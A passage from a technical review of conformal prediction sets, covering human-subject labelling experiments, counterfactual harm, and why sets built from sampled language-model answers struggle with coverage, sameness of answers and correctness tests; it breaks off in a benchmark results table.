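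### Corrupted photos and a thousand labels

Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result with a much longer list of labels. They asked 600 people to label photos from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and analysed the responses of 599. The model, an image classifier called Wide ResNet, labelled 82.5% of ordinary photos correctly. Each of four groups, with about 150 people per group, saw either no predictions, the top label with its probability (Top-1), the top ten labels with their probabilities (Top-10), or a conformal set at α = 0.05 without probabilities. Participants could reject the suggestions and search all 1,000 labels.

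Each person labelled 16 photos. Twelve of these were out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the photos used for training and calibration, because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost. The researchers also sorted the photos by set length and by difficulty. They counted a photo as easy if the model gave its true label a probability of at least about 0.49, and the model's first guess was right for every easy photo in the experiment. These are estimated accuracies for four kinds of photo:

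| Photos | Average set length | Top-1 | Top-10 | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The paper is inconsistent about the average set length in the first row. It is 2.6 in the discussion of the results but 8.0 in the table of photos, which lists 2.6 for the easy photos.

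On the easy corrupted photos, all three displays always contained the right label, so extra labels could only distract. The probabilities may also have helped people who saw the Top-1 or Top-10 display. On hard ordinary photos, accuracy with conformal sets dropped from 74.2% with shorter sets to 52.8% with longer ones, which averaged 51 labels.

On the hard corrupted photos, conformal sets contained the right label 90% of the time, while Top-10 lists contained it for 60% of the photos with shorter sets and 20% of those with longer ones. People shown the sets therefore did better than people shown the lists, but they still missed the right label about half the time. Unaided people scored 23.6% on the photos with shorter sets and 52.2% on those with longer ones, so the longer sets, with about 91 labels, gave no benefit over no aid.

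Overall, accuracy was 66% with conformal sets, 64% with Top-10, 63% with Top-1 and 41% without help. This ranking depends on the mix of photos. People scored 73% with sets and 76% with Top-10 on ordinary photos, but 63% with sets and 59% with Top-10 on corrupted ones. If three quarters of the photos had been ordinary, Top-10 would have led by about one point.

The choice of photos also favoured the sets. Across all the photos with the five corruptions, sets contained the right label about 80% of the time and Top-10 lists about 70%. Among the 40 corrupted photos used in the experiment, the figures were 95% and 70%. One version of the paper concludes that large sets can be more useful than Top-k displays on unexpected photos, and another adds "at least when coverage remains high". High coverage isn't guaranteed for corrupted photos, because they aren't exchangeable with the calibration photos.

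Zhang and colleagues call the advantages of sets relatively small and note that the 25,000 photos used for calibration might be more useful as extra training data. Participants didn't value sets especially highly. They would have paid an average of $1.78 to keep them for another round, compared with $1.84 for Top-10 and $1.70 for Top-1, although the researchers consider this measure noisy.

About 39% of participants shown conformal sets said they looked at the model's labels first and then checked them against their own judgement, while about 23% said they formed their own idea first. These are different strategies in decision theory, so an average over participants combines people who used the same display differently.

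### Forcing people to choose from the set

Participants in both of those experiments could answer with a label outside the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people do better when they must choose from the set. In the strict version, people could choose only labels in the set. The lenient version added an "Other" option that let them choose any label. The study's 2,751 participants made 194,407 predictions about 1,200 photos with 16 possible labels. The model was VGG-19, an older image classifier, and the calibration set had 120 photos. Unaided people were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

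The strict version led to higher accuracy across all the competitive values of α. This is plausible because leaving the set can help only when the set omits the right label. Suppose sets contain the right label for 95 of 100 photos. If people leave the set and answer correctly on two of the other five, but leave it and answer incorrectly on six of the 95 that they would otherwise have gotten right, they lose four correct answers overall.

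Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also treat α as a setting to tune. Lowering it makes the sets less likely to omit the right label but leaves people with a harder choice. The best value depends on how people choose, so the researchers developed an algorithm that learns it from the participants' answers.

With 120 calibration photos there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each separately would take many trials. The algorithm needs fewer trials because it relies on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that a person who picks the right label from one set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contained it. If the algorithm always tests the middle threshold of those remaining, it can use each answer to infer what would have happened at at least half of the untested ones, so it can cover all 120 in about seven trials.

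Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with two different displays of the same photo. A weaker version, called interventional monotonicity, concerns only average accuracy and can be tested. It held in the experiment for all but the easiest photos, meaning that people were more accurate with smaller sets as long as the sets contained the right label.

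In Cresswell and colleagues' comparison, short sets may have seemed helpful because they came with easier photos. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez paired each photo with sets of different lengths and compared photos of similar difficulty, so easier photos were not the only reason short sets helped. But part of the benefit came from requiring people to choose a label from the set. If the set contains the right label, a random guess is right half the time with two labels and an eighth of the time with eight.

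### Harm to people who would have been right

When a set omits the right label, a forced choice guarantees an error, even for a person who would have recognised the answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define counterfactual harm as a case where someone who was right alone would have been wrong with the system. (Noorani and colleagues apply the same term to joint sets.)

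Under counterfactual monotonicity, such omissions are the only source of harm. If Ŷ is the person's unaided answer, the harm rate is

H = P(Ŷ = Y and Y ∉ C(X)).

A hospital could therefore estimate the harm before anyone used the system, from doctors' unaided diagnoses of past cases with known answers.

Interventional monotonicity, the weaker assumption, gives only a range for the harm rate. Suppose unaided people are right on 760 of 1,000 photos, and the sets omit the right label on 50 photos, including 30 that people got right alone. The harm rate is then 3% under the stronger assumption but could be anywhere from 3% to 25% under the weaker one. The extra 22 points come from the 220 photos where the set contains the right label but unaided people were wrong. The weaker assumption rules out only a drop in average accuracy, so for each of these answers that the sets correct, they could also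 turn one right answer into a wrong one.

Straitouri and colleagues cap the harm with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the rate of missed labels. With 999 calibration cases and a cap of 3%, the method uses a threshold at which at most 29 cases are harmful. It adds one to allow for the new case, and (29 + 1)/1,000 is 3%. In tests on human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so a hospital might have to accept lower average accuracy to protect people who would have been right on their own.

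Forcing people to choose from a prediction set is most concerning for experts, because someone who is always right without help can only become less accurate. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the rule harms such a person as often as the set omits the right label. Accuracy gains among people who are right 76% of the time therefore don't justify imposing the same rule on specialists.

### Why the results differ

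Cresswell and colleagues found that conformal sets beat fixed lists on all three tasks, while Zhang and colleagues found an advantage only on some hard photos. Much of the difference probably comes from set length. Cresswell and colleagues' sets averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels and were compared with three-label lists without probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' sets averaged as many as 91 labels for one group of photos, and the displays they were compared with included probabilities.

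Zhang and colleagues also balanced the photos by set length, which made long sets more common than they would be in ordinary use. In their pool of 25,000 ordinary photos, 13,967 had sets with at most one label. In a random sample from this pool, a conformal set would usually show the same label as a Top-1 display.

The experiments agree that people do best with short sets, and that they can still choose wrongly when the set includes the right label. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the set included the right label in 60% of the cases where people with sets mislabelled an ordinary photo, so high coverage doesn't ensure high accuracy.

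The evidence conflicts on whether people also find cases with long sets hard. In Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, unaided people did worse on items with longer sets. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, unaided people did much better on the hard corrupted photos with longer sets than on those with shorter ones. Each group had only ten photos, so a few unusual ones may explain the reversal. But blur or frost can also confuse a model more than a person, and a long set is then a reason to rely on one's own judgment.

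People also contributed most on corrupted photos. With conformal sets they scored 63%, compared with 52% for the model alone and 38% for people alone. On ordinary photos, people with sets only matched the model's 73%. This limits the case for forcing people to choose from the set, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested on photos like those used for calibration. For the worst corruption in Zhang and colleagues' pool, a severe glass-like blur, sets contained the right label only 72% of the time. Forcing people to choose from those sets would have made at least 28% of their answers wrong.

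### Limits of short labelling tasks

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing tasks that need no training. Straitouri and colleagues cite one result with clinicians, from a study in which Jain and others tested a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. That figure measures the benefit of the whole tool, so it can't show whether a set helped more than a single diagnosis would have.

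Participants in the labelling tasks had little information that the model lacked. In Cresswell and colleagues' object task, they arguably had less information than the model, because the photo disappeared almost immediately. These experiments therefore don't measure whether a prediction set makes a doctor more or less likely to use knowledge that the model lacks.

The main measure was the share of correct labels, which counts every error equally. It therefore can't show whether prediction sets help people avoid the worst outcomes, which is one of the theoretical reasons to use them.

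The sessions were also short. Zhang and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on 16 photos, and people in the other two large experiments made roughly 70 decisions each. Sessions this short can't show whether people stop checking the sets after months of use, or lose the skill to notice when a set is wrong. Cresswell and colleagues also showed participants the right answer after every response, so they could learn how reliable the sets were, but a telehealth doctor may not get that feedback.

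All these tasks had one correct label on a list the researchers fixed in advance. Even with 1,000 labels, participants in Zhang and colleagues' study could search the whole list when the model's suggestions looked wrong, but no such list exists for a paragraph or a computer program.

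## Theory: what fails when the possible answers cannot be listed

Prediction sets for numbers work well even though they contain infinitely many answers, so infinity alone does not explain why prediction sets fail for paragraphs and programs. Suppose a model estimates from a scan that a melanoma is 2.0 mm thick, and the calibrated threshold allows an error of up to 0.4 mm. The set then contains every thickness from 1.6 to 2.4 mm. Two endpoints describe this set completely, without a list of its members, because numbers are ordered and the set is an unbroken range. A doctor can see immediately that 2.2 mm is in the set and 3.0 mm is not.

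A finite candidate space, on the other hand, can be unmanageable, as with the 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues write in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that a threshold can be made usable either by checking every candidate or by describing the resulting set compactly, as an interval does. Three possible diagnoses can be checked one by one, and a set of possible thicknesses can be described as an interval, but neither approach works for free text. Researchers therefore usually build the set from a sample of the model's answers, which may not include the right one. They also need a rule for when two differently worded answers are the same, and a test for whether an answer is correct. A method that solves one of these problems can still fail on the others.

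### Sets that nobody can write out

A program that can compute the model's probability for any text can still calibrate a threshold as usual and check whether a particular string meets it. The threshold defines a set of strings with the promised coverage, but nobody can write the set out or read it.

A rough calculation shows how large the prediction set could be. Suppose the threshold just admits a 20-token answer in which the model gave every token a probability of 0.5. The whole answer has a probability of 0.5^20, or about one in a million. The set contains every string at least that probable, and since probabilities add up to at most one, there could be up to about a million of them. For a 100-token answer, the limit is about 10^30. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes a common adjustment that takes a root of the probability according to the answer's length,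 so that long answers don't score badly just for being long. The set is still no easier to list, because a cut-off of 0.5 per token can admit up to 2^L strings of L tokens, for every length L.

Another idea is to imitate a prediction interval by including every text within a certain distance of the model's answer. Noorani and colleagues point out that we can define a distance between texts, but the set of all texts within that distance has no simple description. A reader who sees one sentence and a radius can't tell what else the set contains. If distance means the number of changed words, "The patch is benign" and "The patch is malignant" are only one word apart, despite their opposite meanings.

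Companies also often withhold the information a program would need to score arbitrary texts. Dobriban notes that users of the most powerful commercial models see only the output, or at best the output and its probability. Without that information, a program can only send the model the same question repeatedly and collect the answers.

### Answers the model never gave

Suppose the software samples K answers to each question and builds the prediction set from them. A question is matchable if its reference answer matches at least one of the samples, and the matchability rate π is the share of questions for which this happens. If a question isn't matchable, no selection from the samples contains the right answer, whatever the threshold. Coverage is therefore

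P(covered) = P(covered | matchable) × π ≤ π.

If only 70% of questions are matchable, no threshold can reach 90% coverage. A method may still guarantee 90% coverage among the matchable questions, but that guarantees only 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% coverage overall. Users also can't tell which questions the guarantee applies to, because checking whether a question is matchable requires knowing the right answer.

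*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) calls this limit the matchability ceiling. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) and *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) express it as a minimum achievable error rate. Some earlier methods avoided the limit by assuming that the right answer always appears among the samples, an assumption that *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) calls unrealistic.

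When none of the model's samples correctly answers a calibration question, there is no correct sample to score. One option is to give that question an infinite nonconformity score. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, so ten such questions are enough to make it infinite. A classifier could then still meet its coverage guarantee by listing every label, but a system that has only the samples could return all of them and still miss the correct answer.

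The calibration set also gives an estimate of the ceiling. If 300 of 999 calibration questions are unmatchable, the formula from Li and colleagues puts the lowest achievable error rate at 300/1,000, or 30%. (Their calibration rule also counts the new question as a possible miss, so it can work only from 30.1% upwards.)

Drawing more samples raises the maximum coverage of a prediction set only if the model sometimes gives the right answer. If it does so with probability q on each draw, the chance that at least one of K draws is right is 1 − (1 − q)^K. At q = 0.01, 50 draws include a right answer about 40% of the time, and 500 draws about 99% of the time. If q is one in a million, any practical number of draws is unlikely to include a right answer.

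To get above the ceiling, the software must sometimes return something other than sampled answers, such as an abstention or an "everything else" label that stands for all unseen answers. If the sampled answers include a correct one for 70% of questions and the target is 90%, that label must appear on at least 20% of all questions, and on more if the software can't tell which questions need it.

### What repeated answers reveal

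A sample can be used to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not yet seen or, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes it, the probability that the next observation will be new. The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, is the number of answers that appear exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 50 draws include ten answers that appear once, the estimate is 10/50 = 0.20.

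This works because ten of the 50 draws gave answers that appear nowhere else in the sample, so a draw removed at random has a 10-in-50 chance of having an answer not found in the other 49. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after 49 draws, which is slightly larger than after 50. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), the average estimate after n draws is Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))^(n−1), while the average missing mass is Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))^n. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

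With a small sample, though, the missing mass can be far from its average. For 50 draws, a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) guarantees only that the missing mass has at most a 14% chance of exceeding its average by 0.2 or more. When the missing mass is small, it is also hard to estimate with low relative error. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator can reliably keep the relative error low for every distribution, even as the sample grows.

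The main limitation is that the estimate describes the model's next answer, not the truth, and a larger sample can't fix this. Suppose a village school opened in 1901 and the model answers "1887" in all 50 samples. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0, yet the right year is missing. If the model instead answers "1901" 40 times and gives ten other years once each, the estimate is higher, at 0.20, even though the right year is now in the sample and the set can contain it.

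Noorani and colleagues derive their use of missing mass by first assuming that the model draws answers from the true distribution, in which case the two questions have the same answer. Their practical algorithm drops this assumption. It uses the Good-Turing estimate as part of a nonconformity score and calibrates that score on questions with known answers. A poor estimate then makes the sets less informative but doesn't invalidate their coverage, because the sets can include the "everything else" label.

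Azizi tested how well the Good-Turing estimate detects a missing reference answer, using 29 combinations of model and dataset and 50 sampled answers per question. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question whose answer is missing gets a higher score than one whose answer is present. The Good-Turing estimate averaged 0.550, where guessing gives 0.5. The test may somewhat understate how well the estimate works, because Azizi's standard procedure draws ten answers to each of five rewordings of a question, while the theory assumes 50 independent draws from one distribution. But a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer will produce a low estimate under either procedure.

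### When two answers count as the same

Counting repeated answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. Dobriban gives the example of "15 pages" and "fifteen pages", which a program that compares strings would treat as different. If a model expresses one fact in 50 different sentences, comparing strings gives 50 answers seen once each and a Good-Turing estimate of 1.00. Comparing meanings gives one answer seen 50 times and an estimate of 0.

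Software usually sorts the sampled answers into semantic clusters, which are groups it treats as having the same meaning. One method uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts can be compared for similarity. Azizi takes the first sampled answer, puts every answer with a similarity to it of at least 0.7 into its cluster, and repeats the process with the remaining answers. The result can depend on the order of the samples. Suppose answer B has a similarity of 0.75 to both A and C, but A and C have a similarity of only 0.60. If B comes first, all three form one cluster. If A comes first, A and B form a cluster and C is left alone. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A should mean the same as C, but A and C can fall below the similarity cut-off even when the other two pairs are above it.

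The choice of encoder can matter even more. Azizi kept the same sampled answers and the same numerical cut-offs but changed the encoder used for clustering and for matching the reference answers. These are the results for the small model Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and other named things:

| Sentence encoder | Share of questions matched | Coverage on test questions | Average clusters per set |
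|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L12 | 52.2% | 52.7% | 2.13 |
| mpnet (Azizi's default) | 53.6% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| bge-large | 76.2% | 72.7% | 1.65 |
| e5-large | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The last row shows full coverage with a single answer per set because the encoder merged answers that should have stayed separate, so every reference answer counted as a match. The model itself did not improve between the first row and the last. Choosing a separate cut-off for each encoder would probably avoid this extreme result, but the measured ceiling would still depend on the cut-off.

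Other rules have a similar weakness because they rely on another model's judgement, which can be wrong. Li and colleagues treat two answers as the same if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other, and Noorani and colleagues ask a language model whether two answers are equivalent. The right rule also depends on how someone will use the answer. "Take aspirin" and "take 81 mg of aspirin a day" may be equivalent in a quiz about drug types but not for a patient.

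### When correctness is not a yes-or-no question

Some questions have many correct answers that don't mean the same thing. Two programs can sort a list in different ways, and both can be right. Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore replace the reference answer with an admissibility function A(x, y), which is 1 if answer y passes a chosen test for input x and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the test might be a collection of inputs with known outputs. The guarantee becomes

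P(at least one y in C(X) has A(X, y) = 1) ≥ 1 − α.

With this guarantee, a programmer who receives ten programs knows that the set probably includes one that passes, but not which one. If she can run the test herself, she can keep a program that passes and ignore the rest. Otherwise, she has to judge all ten by reading them.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the test. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* objects that tests of admissibility or implication may accept incomplete or misleading answers. A program can pass every test case and fail on an input that nobody tried. For mathematics, Dobriban notes that a final number is easy to check but the reasoning is much harder, because a fair test must accept every valid argument, not just the one in the reference solution. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge, and then they have to assess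 its reliability.

Long answers are also hard to judge because they are usually only partly right. Suppose a report makes 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true. The chance that all 20 are true is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a test that requires every claim to be true would reject most such reports and lower the matchability rate. Allowing two errors would let more reports pass, but one of those errors might be in something critical, such as a drug dose. Ten sampled reports might also have errors in different places, so that every true claim appears in at least one report but no report is wholly correct. One way around these problems is to split the text into claims and assess each one.

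A request for a poem has no correct answer for the prediction set to contain, although a reader can prefer one poem to another. Coverage therefore has no meaning until someone defines which poems are acceptable.

### Variety without doubt

A model can give many different answers to an open question without lacking any knowledge, as with the cities on the Danube. Azizi uses the question "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers: Pretoria for the executive, Cape Town for parliament and Bloemfontein for the judiciary. If a model gives each city a third of the time, its answers have an entropy of 1.58 bits, the same as if it were guessing evenly among three years for the opening of the village school.

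At most one year in {1887, 1901, 1912} is right, so the reader needs a source, whereas every city in {Pretoria, Cape Town, Bloemfontein} is right, and the reader needs to know what distinguishes them. Coverage can also mislead when several answers are valid. If the calibration data list only Pretoria as the reference answer, the set {Cape Town, Bloemfontein} counts as a miss although both cities are valid answers.

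Researchers differ on whether to call ambiguity in a question aleatoric or epistemic. Azizi classes it as aleatoric, since nothing can remove it while the wording stays fixed. Dobriban classes the ambiguity in "Write a paragraph about an economist" as epistemic, since asking "Which economist?" would reduce it. Both are reasonable, but only Dobriban assumes that the user is available to answer a question. For a system that can ask, the practical distinction is whether the user can resolve the uncertainty.

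In creative writing, the user may want variety. Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025), in *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, measured how much human writers vary and used that as a standard for models. They took 500 story prompts from a Reddit community, each with ten human stories. Four language models each wrote ten stories per prompt under each of five sampling settings, making 100,000 stories in all.

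For each group of ten stories, the researchers computed the average difference between pairs in meaning, vocabulary and grammar. These three averages gave each prompt a point in three-dimensional space. The researchers drew the smallest convex shape around the 500 human points and another around the points for each combination of model and setting, then scored how closely each model shape agreed with the human one, from 0 to 1. The best combination scored 0.434. The two models trained to follow instructions showed more variety than the two base models, with shapes averaging 172% of the human volume compared with 49%, but the two kinds of model had similar agreement scores.

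Garces Arias and colleagues call these shapes credal sets, but the points are diversity scores, not probability distributions, so the shapes aren't credal sets in Chau and colleagues' sense. The shapes also depend heavily on the most extreme prompts, and they don't show which prompt produced which point, so a model could vary its stories on the wrong prompts and still produce a similar shape. The largest model had 8 billion parameters and the oldest was GPT-2, so the 0.434 is weak evidence about current systems.

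The experiment is more useful for showing that the right amount of variety depends on the prompt. Human stories differed a lot in meaning for 19% of prompts and relatively little for another 19%, so no single level of variety indicates that a model is unsure. Variety also depends on the sampling settings. Garces Arias and colleagues attribute between 39% and 72% of what they call epistemic uncertainty to these settings, which include the temperature, a control on how often the software picks less probable tokens. A user can change the temperature without changing the model itself, so the spread of sampled answers is at best an indirect measure of how unsure the model is.

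### Finding prompts to calibrate on

Conformal prediction needs calibration cases that are exchangeable with future ones. A skin clinic can approximate this with recent photos from its own patients, but a general assistant may get a request for a poem, then a tax question, then a bug report. Dobriban points out that the distribution of prompts depends on how future users behave, which nobody fully knows. Users may also ask harder questions once they learn that the system handles easy ones.

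Each calibration prompt also needs a known answer or a workable way to check answers. Trivia and arithmetic are much easier to check than business plans and literature reviews, so calibration data will tend to overrepresent questions with short, clear answers. A threshold computed from those questions has no coverage guarantee on other kinds of questions.

Training data can cause a less visible failure. Dobriban warns that public test questions may leak into a model's training data. If calibration questions leak, the model will do better on them than on new ones, so the threshold will be too strict and the sets will omit the right answer more often than the stated error rate allows. The estimated matchability rate will be too high for the same reason.

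The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not just the model. Changing the temperature, the number of samples, the sentence encoder or the correctness test can change the scores, so the threshold needs to be recomputed. A company that updates its model without notice can invalidate a threshold others computed for the old version.

### What an alternative must do

An alternative might show sampled answers, remove doubtful claims, report a confidence score, ask the user a question or abstain. Each of these avoids some of the problems above and leaves others in place. A good test of an alternative should establish the following:

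- A person can read and use the output in the time available. Ten full reports don't meet this requirement, even if one of them is correct.
- The reported error rate covers all questions, including those for which the model never produced a right answer. The results also show how often the system abstained or gave an uninformative answer, since a system that refuses every question makes no errors.
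- The rule for sameness agrees with human judgement on a sample of answers, and the results don't depend on one choice of encoder or cut-off.
- Passing the correctness test means that the answer is good enough for its intended use. If an answer can be partly right, the results show which parts the guarantee covers.
- The output helps the user distinguish a question with several good answers from one that the model can't answer. The user can resolve the first by choosing or clarifying, but the second requires a source or an expert.
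- The calibration prompts resemble the prompts that the system will receive, and the model, sampling settings and scoring rules stay the same after calibration.

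## Benchmark tests of sets made from sampled answers

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers or an automatic check. Researchers can use it to run a method thousands of times and measure how often its sets contain a right answer, how long the sets are and how often the method abstains. No human reads the sets, so the results depend on the program that marks answers right or wrong.

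### Sampling with a calibrated stopping rule

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, build the set one answer at a time instead of searching the space of all possible texts:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gave it too low a probability (adjusted for length), or if it overlaps too much with an answer already in the set.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set and compute a confidence score for the whole set.
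4. Stop if the score is high enough or if 20 draws have been made. If not, return to step 1.

This procedure requires three cut-offs: the minimum probability, the maximum overlap and the confidence needed to stop. Split conformal prediction calibrates only one, so Quach and colleagues instead use a framework called Learn Then Test. They test many combinations of cut-offs and accept one only if there is statistical evidence that it fails rarely enough. A combination fails on a question when the resulting set contains no acceptable answer.

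Suppose the user tolerates a failure rate of ε = 0.3 and the calibration set has 100 questions. If a combination's true failure rate were 30%, it would fail on 22 or fewer questions only 4.8% of the time. So 22 failures are evidence at the 5% level that the true rate is no higher than 30%, but 23 would be too many. Testing many combinations would raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The researchers therefore use part of the data to rank the combinations from most to least promising, test them in that order on the rest, and stop at the first one that fails the test. From those that passed, they choose the one that best balances short sets and few wasted draws.

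The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, long-run coverage is at least 1 − ε. The experiments used δ = 0.05. Split conformal prediction has no such protection against an unlucky calibration set, like the one that left the skin clinic with 87% coverage. To provide this protection, the method passes a combination only if its observed failure rate is clearly below the target. If no combination passes, the method returns no sets for any question.

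Each task has its own admission test:

| Task | Model | An answer is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder joined to GPT-2 small | A classifier gives it the same labels for 14 conditions as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | It scores at least 0.35 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, against a human summary |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B | It matches a reference answer exactly, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation |

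Exact matching tends to be too strict because it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the test is stricter than the user's real standard. The other two tests can also be too lenient. The X-ray classifier marks each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned, so a report that calls a condition mild when the radiologist called it severe could still pass. A news summary can name the wrong winner of an election and still share most of its words with the human version. For X-ray reports and news summaries, the guarantee is therefore about matching labels and shared words, which are only rough signs that a text is correct.

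On all three tasks, the failure rate averaged over 100 trials never exceeded the target. The trials left out targets that 20 draws could not reach. Averaged across the targets, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets for the trivia questions that were less than half the size of those from a baseline that drew a fixed number of answers and kept them all. For the longer texts, the baseline's sets were about as small, and the main benefit was fewer draws when the program stopped as soon as a single answer was probable enough.

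Quach and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't extend to conversations, where each prompt depends on the previous ones.

### Predicting how many draws a question needs

Shahrokhi and colleagues choose the number of draws before making any. Their method, called generative prediction sets (GPS), works as follows:

1. Sample many answers to each of a group of training questions, and record the share that pass the correctness test. Train a small predictor to estimate this share, f, from the question alone.
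2. Find the smallest number of draws, q, for which the chance that all of them fail, (1 − f)^q, is at most α. This is ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉.
3. For each calibration question, count the draws K up to and including the first right answer. If 25 draws all fail, record K as 26.
4. Use the shortfall, max(0, K − q), as the nonconformity score, and compute the conformal threshold from these scores.
5. For a new question, add the threshold to q. If the total is at most 25, draw that many answers and return the distinct ones. Otherwise, abstain.

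If α = 0.2 and the threshold is 4, an easy question with f = 0.6 has q = 2, so the system draws 2 + 4 = 6 answers. A harder question with f = 0.2 has q = 8 and gets 12 draws. At f = 0.05, q is 32, and the 36 draws required exceed the budget, so the system abstains.

This turns the problem into regression, because the quantity to bound is a number. The total from step 5 is an upper limit for K, and K stays within it exactly when at least one of the drawn answers is right. Unlike Quach and colleagues' method, this one can abstain on hard questions and still answer easy ones. But it doesn't assess the answers, so it can't remove poor ones from the set.

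Shahrokhi and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model solved about 85% of the problems in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, within 25 draws, so any method limited to those draws must abstain on some problems to get its failure rate below 15%. The older method abstained on every problem until the target failure rate reached 20%, and still abstained in some trials until it reached 25%. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the older method's filters, which sometimes discard right answers. The safety margin in its statistical test probably contributes too. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data science code, the older method found no usable cut-offs at any target from 10% to 50%.

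Outsiders can't access GPT-4o-mini's activations, so the better version of GPS estimated f from those of Phi-2, a much smaller open model that processed the same question. It abstained less than the older method on most benchmarks, but not on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with only 150 examples for training the predictor. At targets of 30% and above, where abstentions became rare, the two methods produced sets of similar size.

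### How each method accounts for missing answers

At a target failure rate of about 10%, the better version of GPS returned a set with a right answer for at least 45% of all questions on MATH, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. That may seem to contradict the promised coverage of 90%. The proof avoids the contradiction by treating an abstention as a set that contains every possible answer, and therefore the right one. The guarantee is then

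P(the set contains a right answer, or the system abstains) ≥ 1 − α.

On a benchmark where 45% of questions got a set containing a right answer, the system would have to abstain on at least another 45% to reach 90% coverage. Shahrokhi and colleagues therefore also report the share of all questions that got a finite set containing a right answer, which is much more informative to a user.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, presents CPQ, a method that decides when to stop querying the model by estimating how much another sample would reduce the missing mass. If the sampled answers are all wrong, a set with the "everything else" label still counts as covering the right answer. Unlike with GPS, the reader sees the sampled answers alongside the label.

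The feasibility-aware method that Li, Hu and colleagues published in March 2026 limits the target error rate instead. In the earlier example, where 300 of 999 calibration questions are unmatchable, a target error rate of 40% allows 399 misses. The 300 unmatchable questions count as misses, so the threshold may exclude the right answer on at most 99 of the other 699. The coverage figure then includes the questions the model couldn't answer, but the user has to accept a lower figure.

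Other methods exclude questions for which no sampled answer is correct. ConU, which Zhiyuan Wang and others published in 2024, scores each sampled answer by how often its meaning recurs and how well it agrees with the other samples. Azizi points out that ConU's guarantee requires a correct candidate for every calibration question and assumes one for every test question. The guarantee therefore covers how often the threshold keeps a correct answer that the model has already produced.

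COPU adds the true answer to the candidates by hand. This shows whether the scoring rule would admit the true answer if it were present, which is useful for comparing scoring rules. But in real use the true answer isn't known, so nobody can add it. Calibration lists that always contain the true answer also aren't exchangeable with real lists that sometimes lack it. Coverage measured this way can therefore be far higher than the share of users who would find the right answer in their set.

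### Coverage against the matchability ceiling

Azizi measured how large that difference can be. His method, CAELUM, also tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance. The model writes five versions of a question, each a rewording or clarification, and CAELUM compares 50 sampled answers, ten for each version. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, CAELUM counts the variation as ambiguity. It counts variation within a single version as ignorance.

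The nonconformity score is the share of answers in clusters larger than the one containing the right answer. If three clusters hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers and the right answer is in the second, the score is 0.6. If the right answer is in none of them, the score is 1. The software then divides each score by a weight that grows with the two kinds of uncertainty. The setting λ controls how much ignorance counts relative to ambiguity, and Azizi chose the λ that gave the smallest sets on separate data.

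The test used 2,104 questions from six benchmarks and three small open models, with a coverage target of 90%. TriviaQA, OpenNQ and PopQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA consists of questions that its creators selected for being hard for GPT-4. AmbigQA and AmbigInst mix ambiguous and clear requests. Coverage on held-out questions was:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
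|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
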